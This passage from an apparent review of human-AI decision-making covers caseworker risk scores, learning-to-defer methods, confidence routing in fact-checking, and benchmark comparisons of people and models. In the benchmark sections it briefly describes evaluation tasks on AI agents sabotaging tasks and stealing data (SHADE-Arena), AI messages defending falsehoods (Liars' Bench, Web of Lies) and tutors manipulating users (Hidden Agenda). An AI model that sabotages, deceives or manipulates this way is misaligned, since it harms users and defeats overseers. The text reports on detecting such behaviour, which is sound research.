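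The investigation results also suggest that the workers had noticed real differences between families. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with the same main title, also found that workers followed wrong scores less often.

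The workers could look up the correct records themselves, but a repaired tool would use the same records, so this was not quite a case of broken legs. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined an error as a gap between the displayed score and the corrected one. They therefore showed that the workers' decisions were closer to a working tool's than to a broken one's, not that people can outperform a working tool. Still, any software can develop a fault, and its past accuracy doesn't help predict one. The workers had also learned the job before the tool arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who had always had a score would catch the same mistakes.

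### Later studies of caseworkers

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool when it was working properly. Their randomised trial covered 4,681 children in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers always made the final decision about which reports to investigate. For families chosen at random, they could consult a score for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years.

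In this setting, the workers always had information the tool lacked, because its inputs did not include the current allegation. A child with no history of contact with the agency might get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history might get a high score even if the new report did not amount to abuse or neglect.

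Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, a difference that was just statistically significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They mentioned family structure and recent changes slightly more often in their notes, and the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm than the children that teams without the score decided not to investigate. Grimon and Mills suggest that teams with the score spent less effort piecing together a family's history and could focus more on the new allegation.

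The trial also suggests that teams would have gained little by following the score more closely. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams without the tool did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average for all children in the control group. When teams had the tool, the figure for such children was only 0.1, so a rule forcing them to investigate every top score would have added little. The researchers also estimated the results of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Teams with the tool did better than this, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

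These workers did well when they had both the score and the final say, so the trial doesn't support withholding the score. It also doesn't show that they used every score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. That may be sensible, since a mid-range score gives little reason to change a decision.

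### Questions about what people want

Another argument for the human's final say does not depend on who predicts better. An answer about which of two treatments a patient prefers can only be checked against what the patient wants. The patient's judgement is part of what makes the answer correct, so an AI that contradicts a settled and informed preference cannot be more accurate than the patient. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of a machine that is unsure what its user wants, formalizes a version of this argument.

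The argument is sound, but it supports giving the final say only to the person whose wishes are at stake, who is often not the person with the power to override the AI. A doctor's preferences don't determine what a patient wants, and whether a defendant will return to court doesn't depend on what the judge prefers.

Whether people or the AI are more accurate also depends on the exact question. Suppose 70 out of 100 people prefer one design for a park and 30 prefer another, and an AI always names the first design. If each person is asked which design they prefer themselves, all 100 answer correctly, and the AI is right about only 70 of them. If the question is which design most people prefer, and everyone assumes that others share their taste, only 70 people answer correctly and the AI is right every time.

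People can also be wrong about what will satisfy them. Someone who takes a job because they expect to enjoy it is making a prediction, and an AI with records of thousands of similar people might make a better one. Even if it does, the person may still be entitled to choose the job because they have a right to run their own life.

### Accuracy is one aim among several

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* argues that relative accuracy is too narrow a standard for judging how people and AI work together. A person and an AI who are both bad at a task can achieve complementarity by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone. Their combined accuracy can rise while their errors fall more heavily on one group of people. Measuring complementarity also requires the right answers, which nobody has when the decision is made. The paper proposes asking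 instead whether someone affected by a decision, such as a patient, has good reason to accept it. That depends partly on how accurate the person and the AI have been together, but also on whether they are predicting the right thing, how they treat different groups, and who monitors the process and answers for its mistakes.

The most convincing argument for the human's final say that does not rest on predictive accuracy is that a tool may not predict what people need to know. In Colorado, the tool estimated the risk of foster care, but workers had to decide whether an investigation would help. In the previous year, the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, and another visit to them might have achieved little. Even a perfect forecast of foster care would not have been enough for workers to decide whom to visit. A developer could try to build a tool that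 predicts the benefit of a visit, but until one exists, people have to make that judgement.

The evidence on whether people or algorithms decide more fairly is mixed. Grimon and Mills estimate that following the score alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers chose to, without protecting those children better. But Rittenhouse (2026) found that giving workers in Allegheny County a score narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. Riley cites research on bail in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants.

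Accountability is a better reason to keep a person in charge, because an official who made a decision can be required to explain it and change it on appeal. The benefit is small if the official approves whatever the machine recommends.

Human review also takes time, which the epistemology paper counts against it:

net gain = reduction in errors − λ × cost of the human's involvement

Here λ is the smallest reduction in errors that an institution will accept for each unit of resources it spends. Suppose review by a person reduces a hospital's errors from 20 to 16 per 100 cases and takes five hours. If the hospital requires each hour of review to prevent at least one error, λ is 1 and the net gain is 4 − (1 × 5) = −1, so the review is not worth the time. The paper does not require a human contribution in every case. If an AI made no errors on a task, a person who always deferred to it could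 still be part of a reliable process.

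## The case for letting the AI's confidence decide who decides

An institution that pays for every hour of human review has a reason to use those hours on the cases where a person is most likely to improve on the AI. On the third view, it can use the AI's confidence to find those cases. Even a person who is less accurate than the AI on average may well improve on the answers it is unsure of, though they have little to add to its confident ones. The institution therefore needs to compare the accuracy of people and the AI separately at each level of confidence.

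### Two accuracy curves

Among the cases on which the AI has confidence c, let a(c) be the share that the AI gets right and h(c) the share that the person gets right. If the AI is calibrated, a(c) = c by definition, but h(c) has to be measured by having people answer cases from across the AI's full range of confidence.

Both curves usually fall as the AI's confidence drops, but h(c) falls more slowly because the cases that are hard for the AI are hard for people only to the extent that both have the same difficulties. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates two reasons for a system to be unsure: the evidence fits more than one answer, or the case is unlike anything in the system's training data. People will probably struggle with the first kind of case too, but the second may be routine for someone with different experience.

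Suppose an AI has 50% confidence on each of 100 yes/no cases. Half the cases are ambiguous, and the other half are unfamiliar to the AI. If people are right on 50% of the ambiguous cases and 80% of the others, they get 65 right, while the AI gets 50.

The same reasoning applies when the AI is highly confident. Those cases are easy for the AI, but only some of them are easy for people. A person who is more accurate than the AI on average may therefore be less accurate than the AI on the cases where it is most confident.

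A simple model shows how fast h(c) falls. Let q₁ be the person's accuracy on cases the AI gets right, and q₀ the person's accuracy on cases it gets wrong. Among cases with confidence c, a calibrated AI is right on a share c and wrong on the rest. If its confidence is related to the person's accuracy only through whether the AI is right, then

h(c) = c × q₁ + (1 − c) × q₀

The slope of this line is q₁ − q₀, which is less than 1 unless the person is right on exactly the same cases as the AI. The crossing point, where the person and the AI are equally accurate, comes from setting h(c) equal to c:

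crossing point = q₀ / (1 − q₁ + q₀)

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person was right on 60 of the AI's 80 right answers and on 10 of its 20 errors, so q₁ is 0.75 and q₀ is 0.50. Each 10-point drop in the AI's confidence then lowers the person's accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the curves cross at 67%. The other sets of figures from that example give very different results:

| | Person's accuracy where the AI is right | Person's accuracy where the AI is wrong | Crossing point |
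|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 75% | 50% | 67% |
| Person never right where the AI is wrong | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Never both wrong | 63% | 100% | 73% |
| Shi and colleagues | 76% | 37% | 61% |

In the first three rows, the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, yet the crossing point ranges from 0% to 73%. The crossing point depends heavily on how often the person is right when the AI is wrong, which can't be worked out from the average scores. On a yes/no question, an AI's confidence in its preferred answer cannot fall below 50%, so a crossing point below that means the person should never take over.

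The model probably makes h(c) too flat. Cases the AI gets right with low confidence are likely to be harder for people than cases it gets right with high confidence, so people's accuracy will usually fall somewhat faster than the formula implies as the AI's confidence falls. If the same cases were hard for both the AI and the person, the two curves could fall together and might never cross.

The benefit of handing cases over depends on how many there are as well as on the gap between the curves:

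gain in accuracy = share of cases handed over × (person's accuracy on them − AI's accuracy on them)

Lowering the threshold below the crossing point loses some of this gain. Raising it above that point gives people cases that the AI would have judged better, although the total score may at first stay above the AI's own because people still do better on the cases below the crossing point.

The crossing point can also help a person decide whether to override the AI. On a yes/no question, whichever of the two is more accurate at a given level of AI confidence is also right more often when they disagree at that level. A person who judged the case before seeing the AI's answer will therefore usually do better to keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is below the crossing point and defer to the AI when it is above.

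### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers worked on a version of this problem long before language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that could decline to classify an input. Declining avoids some errors but leaves cases unresolved. Chow showed that the best tradeoff is to answer only when the system's most likely answer has a probability above 1 − d, where d is the penalty for declining divided by the penalty for an error.

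*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which d is 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no if it is below 20%, and declines in between. It answers yes at both 88% and 96%, so the system only has to determine which side of each threshold a case falls on.

Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every declined case. If only errors matter, a cost of 0.2 is equivalent to passing each declined case to a person who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. This makes h(c) a horizontal line, but real people are more accurate on some cases than on others.

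Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called their method learning to defer. They proved that it reduces to the older approach when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They illustrated the difference with a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the system would pass these to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty. It should also send the doctor more cases of any illness the doctor knows especially well, even when it is fairly confident.

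Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, wrote the best rule for a single case in a form that closely matches the crossing point. If all errors are equally serious and asking the expert is free, the system should defer when

probability that the AI's best answer is right ≤ probability that the expert is right on this case

This rule can do better than a threshold on the AI's confidence because it uses all the information the system has about the case. Suppose an AI is 70% confident on two equally common kinds of case, and the person is right on 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second. The person averages 65%, so a threshold would leave all these cases to the AI, and 70% would be decided correctly. A system that could tell the two kinds apart would send the person only the first kind, and 80% would be decided correctly.

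Mozannar and Sontag also argue that developers should train the AI and the deferral rule together. In their example, an expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the AI is too simple to handle both groups. If the AI is trained on its own, it tries to fit both groups and does badly on both, but if it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one. The method needs a sample of the expert's past decisions, along with the right answers.

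Later research on learning to defer also covers teams with several experts and predictions of quantities, as *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) recounts. In *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), the human makes every decision, and the system chooses only what information to show them. A single confidence threshold is much cruder than any of these methods, but an institution can apply it to an AI it did not train.

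### A threshold for checking facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested such a threshold on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had labelled every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

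The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, and gave a verdict on each claim and then on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded the runs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average. They took the most common verdict among the remaining runs as the AI's answer, and the share of those runs that gave this verdict as its confidence. With two possible verdicts, confidence could range from 0.5 to 1, and it matched actual accuracy fairly well.

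The human raters were 475 people recruited online, who checked the sentences without AI help but could search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, the majority vote 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

The researchers then used the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, about one in seven, to people. The accuracy figures in the second row of this table, and all its counts of AI errors, are calculations from the published results:

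| Sentences | Number | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy (majority vote) | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% | 111 |
| AI's confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 92% | about 82% | 125 |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% | 236 |

Routing raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a statistically significant improvement over the AI alone. The gain came from the 280 doubtful sentences, on which people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI. That is about 30 more right answers (280 × 0.108), or 1.6% of the 1,918 sentences.

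The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the sentences it was doubtful about than on those it was confident about, while people's accuracy was only about 11 points lower. The argument about shared difficulty predicts this pattern. The paper's appendix gives the overall accuracy of people's majority vote as 84.7% instead of 80.6%. If that figure is right, people scored about 87% on the sentences the AI was confident about, and their accuracy fell by about 16 points on the others, which is still only half the AI's drop.

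The people's errors also overlapped little with the AI's on the doubtful sentences. In a later round, individual raters working without help were right on 71.3% of the doubtful sentences that the AI got right and on about 61.5% of those it got wrong, so they could have corrected many of its errors.

These figures also suggest that a person should override such an AI on the doubtful sentences and defer to it on the others. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent within each group, the person is right in about 62% of disagreements on the doubtful sentences, and the AI is right in about 72% of disagreements on the others.

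More than half of the AI's errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so routing cannot correct them. Sending people the other 1,638 sentences would not help, because people would introduce more errors than they corrected. Correcting the confident errors would require some other sign that an answer might be wrong, such as a fact the AI had missed.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold and measured its benefit on the same sentences, which tends to exaggerate the gain. But the combined accuracy was higher than the AI's alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74, so the result did not depend on a single threshold. They later repeated the exercise with raters who had become more practised, and the same threshold gave 90.3% accuracy. This gives some reassurance about the human ratings, but the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same.

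The human score also combines several raters' answers for each sentence. Individual raters in the later round averaged 67.3% on the doubtful sentences, which would have produced about 19 extra right answers instead of 30, a gain of one percentage point. Reviewing the 280 sentences with 5.5 ratings each would take about 60 hours at the raters' average speed, or roughly two hours for each extra right answer. Checking every sentence that way would take more than 400 hours and be less accurate than using the AI alone.

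### Choosing what to automate

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used one group of people to design their routing rules and a different group to test them, so they did not choose and test a threshold on the same data. They also considered whether people should see the AI's estimate. A rule could automate a case, give it to a person alone, or give it to a person along with the estimate.

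Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that increased with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without web access. The researchers took the probabilities it assigned to the words "true" and "false" and adjusted them to match how often such statements were true. This gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true, so an estimate of 0.2 means 80% confidence that the statement is false.

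In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But how they compared with the AI varied greatly with the AI's confidence.

When the AI's estimate was 0.5, it was no better than a coin toss, and people were right 62% of the time. People were more accurate than the AI only when its estimate was between 0.33 and 0.69, meaning its confidence was below about 67% when it leaned towards "false" or 69% when it leaned towards "true". At higher confidence, people did worse than the AI, even though they could see its estimate and could have matched its accuracy by following it.

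They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was 1 than when it was 0.5. When the AI was confident, they checked its statements less carefully but still didn't follow it as often as they should have.

The main reason seems to be that people trusted their own evidence too much. Of the statements participants rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false. The researchers used a statistical model of how participants combined their own evidence with the AI's estimate, and calculated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal, Moehring and other colleagues, professional radiologists instead judged their own evidence reasonably well but gave the AI too little weight. Advice to trust the AI more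 may therefore suit some professionals better than it suits amateurs.

The researchers concluded from the first-stage results that the best policy was to automate every case with an estimate below 0.33 or above 0.69 and give the rest to people along with the estimate. The second stage collected 80,000 judgements from new participants, who worked under several policies in turn. The figure for the AI alone was calculated from its answers.

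| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, every case | No estimate for the individual case | 68.9% |
| People, every case | The AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, every case | One of three levels (about 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81) | 72.5% |
| AI, every case | – | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | No estimate for the individual case | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's estimate | 74.9% |

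The best policy was 1.6 points more accurate than full automation, the same gain that Jain and colleagues found, and 2.6 points more accurate than having people decide every case with AI help. Its accuracy with new participants was 74.9%, close to the 75.1% predicted from the first-stage results.

Most of the benefit came from deciding whether the AI or a person should handle each case. Once the AI had taken the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the others added 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An estimate near 0.5 gives a person little information about which answer is right.

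The gain of 1.6 points is small compared with those of the perfect selectors in the earlier examples, which had to know the right answers in advance. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a more realistic limit of 75.3% accuracy by finding the best statistical way to combine each participant's stated probability with the AI's estimate. Simple routing therefore captured nearly all the accuracy available from those two numbers, and a larger gain would have required better evidence from the people or the AI.

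The judgements that participants made when they handled every case without the AI's estimates also provide a direct measurement of h(c). The researchers divided the statements into three groups by the AI's estimate:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI's accuracy | Unaided people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 76% | 61% |
| 0.40 to 0.68 | at least 57% | 64% |
| Above 0.68 | 81% | 74% |

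People were more accurate on statements the AI confidently called true than on those it was uncertain about, but slightly less accurate on statements it confidently called false. Overall, the researchers concluded that the statements on which the AI was confident were only slightly easier for people. Using confidence alone therefore has a weakness, because people's accuracy also depended on which answer the AI favoured.

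The participants had one advantage over GPT-4o, which was that they could search the web. A 2026 model with a search tool would probably be unsure about far fewer Wikipedia facts, so there would be fewer cases where people could help. But the participants were amateurs, and trained fact-checkers might remain more accurate than the AI up to a higher level of AI confidence.

### What routing by confidence needs

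Routing by confidence can work only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Otherwise, the best rule is to give every case to whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate overall. Jain and colleagues write that their method needs a well-calibrated AI, but this is stricter than necessary, because a developer can correct poor calibration using past results. That correction does not help when the AI is about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and Xu and colleagues give this as one reason their routing gained little. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of human help, and their routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

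People must also be right more often than the AI on the questions where it is unsure. Even if low confidence correctly identifies the questions the AI is likely to get wrong, the AI should still answer them if people do worse. On the items where Xu and colleagues' model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people working without help were right 28.4% of the time, so its low confidence was a reason to doubt its answer but not to prefer a person's.

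The crossing point also moves over time. Jain and colleagues' individual raters improved from 67.3% to 74.1% on the doubtful sentences as they gained practice, which would justify sending them more cases. A new version of the AI may have different weaknesses, so the old threshold may no longer be right.

A threshold can even change the accuracy of the people it relies on, because it can change the mix of cases they see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods tend to send people an unusual mix. In a set of chest X-rays where the rarer class made up about 3% of the training images, three methods sent people 38% to 48% of the rare cases while aiming to defer only 10% of all images.

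To see how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 participants each to sort 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. Participants who saw mostly one type, whether smooth or non-smooth, were less accurate on that type than participants with a more balanced set. The researchers tentatively suggest that people expect a mixture and begin to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. An institution that measures people's accuracy on a balanced sample may therefore overestimate how well they will do on the cases its threshold sends them. It can check by scoring people on those cases, in the mix and order in which they arrive.

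## Which tasks favour people and which favour AI

Handing a case to a person helps only if people are better than the AI at that kind of case, and how the two compare varies widely between tasks. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini led the majority of raters by 19 points overall, but the gap on individual question sets ranged from 32 points in the model's favour to almost 2 points in people's favour.

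### Nine sets of questions

The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 people recruited online. At least three people answered each question. The participants had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects. They could search the web and use AI tools as long as they did not rely entirely on those tools, so AI may have influenced some of their answers.

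| Dataset | Task | Questions | People (majority) | GPT-5-mini | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 32 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 24 |
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 19 |
| FACTS Search | Facts that take some searching | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 17 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 180 | 81.7% | 98.3% | 17 |
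| SHADE-Arena | Is this agent sabotaging its task? | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 16 |
| Web of Lies | Is this assistant defending a falsehood? | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 7 |
| Hidden Agenda | Is this tutor manipulating the user? | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | −2 |

The overall gap of 19 points excludes SimpleQA, where the model left almost no errors for people to correct. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is also small, but because people and the model both got most of the questions wrong.

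People's lead on Hidden Agenda is one conversation out of 60. It also depends on pooling their votes, because individual raters averaged 77.8%, below the model's score.

Neither people nor the model did well on SHADE-Arena. About two-thirds of the transcripts in the full set counted as sabotage, so someone who answered "suspicious" every time would probably have been more accurate than both. The answer key may partly explain the low scores. Xu and colleagues counted an agent as deceptive only if its hidden task succeeded, so a judge who noticed a failed attempt was marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, found that one transcript did contain the data theft a model had described, although the agent was apparently labelled innocent.

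The averages also don't show differences within each dataset. In FACTS Search, the 12 questions that only people got right each needed just one lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model was better at questions that needed a chain of facts, such as working out who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

In Hidden Agenda, people noticed social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address. The model detected technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as study materials. In SHADE-Arena, people recognised kinds of fraud familiar from everyday life, while the model detected wrong amounts in routine transactions.

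On most of the other datasets, people did best when a question required intuition or familiar knowledge. The model did best at finding a detail in a long text, recalling obscure facts, and doing calculations too large to hold in one's head. These patterns are less certain because each of those datasets had only 5 to 14 questions that people got right and the model got wrong.

To test whether such patterns hold elsewhere, Shi and colleagues turned them into written instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which used them to divide the questions in eight datasets between people and AI. On average, this division scored about one point lower than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the patterns may be specific to particular domains.

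The results in the table would change with more skilled people or better models. Xu and colleagues expect that the results could be very different with experts, particularly on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. People have already lost their narrow lead on Hidden Agenda, where Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, judged 58 of the 60 conversations correctly.

### When people and AI are almost level

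Shi and colleagues found a much smaller overall gap, with 62.5% for people and 65.3% for Claude Sonnet. This is partly because they left out tasks on which AI did very well, while Xu and colleagues looked for datasets with evidence that AI substantially outperformed laypeople on many items. The differences between datasets are therefore more informative than either study's average.

The next table covers the 3,163 questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing. The human answer is the most common one among three raters. The last two columns show a perfect selector's score minus each side's score.

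| Dataset | Task | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Only people right | Only Sonnet right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | Should a household robot refuse this task? | 84.7% | 78.3% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Liars' Bench | Is this AI's message deceptive? | 46.9% | 46.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| FACTS Search | Facts that take some searching | 80.4% | 81.2% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| CulturalBench | Knowledge of different cultures | 71.0% | 72.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
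| Attune | Which of two replies did the user prefer? | 46.1% | 53.4% | 17.0% | 24.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | Is this agent sabotaging its task? | 61.0% | 68.9% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 39.9% | 49.2% | 11.3% | 20.6% |
| Diff-Aware | When should groups get different treatment? | 37.9% | 84.5% | 6.9% | 53.5% |

The model's largest lead is on Diff-Aware, whose questions come from legislation and medical sources that lay raters are unlikely to know. The dataset has only 58 test questions, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

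People have a clear lead only on the household tasks, and that result comes from just 11 raters. They may lead because they refuse more tasks rather than because they understand danger better. On tasks with explicit objects and actions, excluding the longer ones, people and Sonnet disagreed 66 times. In 63 of those cases, people refused a task that Sonnet accepted. Of those 63 tasks, 48 were unsafe and 15 were safe.

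When Sonnet and people disagreed about reports of insider trading in Liars' Bench, Sonnet called the message deceptive in 35 of 37 cases and was wrong in 31 of those 35.

When nearly all the disagreements go in one direction, the two sides probably differ more in strictness than in how well they tell good cases from bad ones, as may have been true of the Wisconsin judge and the bail tool. A developer might therefore remove much of people's advantage by telling the model to be more cautious about household tasks and less suspicious of traders. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had disagreements with people that were split more evenly between the two directions on the household tasks, and it was only about one point less accurate than people on the whole dataset.

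People's successes on CulturalBench may also have a simple explanation, which is that people assumed each question had one right answer. Judges marked each of four proposed answers as true or false, and 1,141 of the 1,227 questions had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true, people won 96 disagreements and Sonnet won 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet won 133 and people won 20.

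All the human scores in the table are majority votes, but the person deciding whether to override an AI is often alone. On CulturalBench, the majority vote of three raters almost matched Sonnet's 72.8%, while individual raters averaged 60.2%. On FACTS Search, individual raters averaged 71.2%, about nine points below the majority vote. On the household tasks, individual raters still beat Sonnet, with 82.9%.

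Human accuracy also varies from study to study. Both teams took 300 questions from FACTS Search, but people were right on 69.4% of the test questions in the first study and 80.4% in the second. The test questions were not exactly the same, and the raters and grading rules differed too. Shi and colleagues found that the number of voters also mattered. In some of their early data, each question had more than seven votes from people working without AI help, but about three from people with AI help. The larger groups voted more accurately, which made the AI help look worse than it was, so the researchers removed the extra ratings.

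### How far the mistakes overlap

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22.0% of the items in the full set. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13% (0.375 × 0.347). Some items are therefore hard for both, which limits how many of Sonnet's mistakes people can correct.

Sonnet's and Gemini's errors are more strongly correlated with each other (0.60) than people's errors are with a model's (0.41). A perfect selector choosing between the two models would score 74.9% on the test questions, while one choosing between people and a model would score 78.1% or 79.1%, depending on the model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate than people overall.

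This way of studying human and machine errors builds on an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. For some photographs, all six people who saw them chose the correct label with high confidence, while at most one of the five networks was right. For others, at least four networks were right and at most one person was.

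To find out when a mixed pair is best, the researchers treated each judge as having noisy evidence for every possible label. Let d be the strength of a judge's evidence, meaning how far the evidence for the right label stands above the evidence for the wrong ones, relative to the noise. Let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' evidence. The best possible combination of the two then has

combined strength = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

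For two equally good judges, this simplifies to d × √(2 / (1 + ρ)). With a correlation of 0.4, about what the researchers found between a person and a network, the combined evidence is 20% stronger than either judge's alone. With a correlation of 0.7, about what they found between two people, it is only 8% stronger.

A mixed pair loses its advantage if one judge is much weaker than the other. Suppose two networks have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and 0.4 with a person. By the formula, pairing a network with the person is better than pairing it with the second network only if the person's evidence is at least 79% as strong as the network's. If the person's evidence is only 40% as strong, adding the person gains nothing.

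Steyvers and colleagues also found in their data that a person paired with an AI beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs only when the difference in accuracy between person and AI fell within a fairly narrow range. That range would be wider, but still limited, if people and machines made completely independent errors. These calculations assume the best possible use of both judges' evidence and confidence, which a person deciding whether to override an AI may not achieve.

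### Diagnosing patients

Some of the widest gaps in AI's favour come from medicine. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians at solving complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). *Science* published the test in October 2026.

The test imitates the steps of a diagnosis. The doctor or AI decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer, rather than receiving a complete file. Tests cost money, so ordering all of them is not a good strategy. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the system as turning a language model into a virtual panel of clinicians. The panel can ask questions, request tests or give a diagnosis, and it checks the cost and its own reasoning before going further.

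The South Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the scores and the conditions the doctors worked under. The main test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

| Cases | Doctors' conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 journal cases | No reference materials | 22% | 83% |
| 304 journal cases | Textbooks and web search | 36% | 83% |
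| Emergency admissions | Not stated | 47% | 80% |

Reference materials narrowed the 61-point gap by 14 points. The remaining 47-point gap is probably larger than it would be in a hospital, because the doctors were generalists. 박 notes a criticism by the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. The gap was 33 points on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary practice.

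The accuracy gap is large enough that a generalist who disagreed with the system on one of the 304 journal cases would need very strong evidence to justify overriding it. The system was wrong on about 52 of those cases. If doctors with reference materials made errors independently of the system, they would be right on about 19 of those 52, but wrong on about 161 of the cases it got right. If the same cases are hard for both, the odds against the doctor would be even worse.

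These were simulated consultations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the results do not show whether patients would do better, and mentions plans for a hospital study. A real doctor can also examine the patient and may notice something missing from the case file.

Recent evidence does not clearly show that doctors are better than AI at choosing treatments. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on various diagnostic problems, including real emergency cases. The synopsis suggests that such models may now give good second opinions on both diagnosis and managing a patient's care, especially early on, when little information is available. It still recommends using them alongside doctors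 until further studies test them in practice.

M3 Global Research describes a study in which language models tended to settle on a diagnosis too early when several were possible. Doctors often have to choose a treatment while the diagnosis is still uncertain, so a model with this tendency could recommend the wrong treatment. But the finding does not show that doctors choose better. A fair comparison would have to test both on the same treatment decisions and take account of what each patient wants, which no case file fully records.

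### Forecasting events

Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-5-mini may have seen some of their public test questions during training. Comparing people and AI on forecasting avoids this problem, because a model cannot have memorised the result of an event that has not happened yet. Every forecast can also be scored once the outcome is known.

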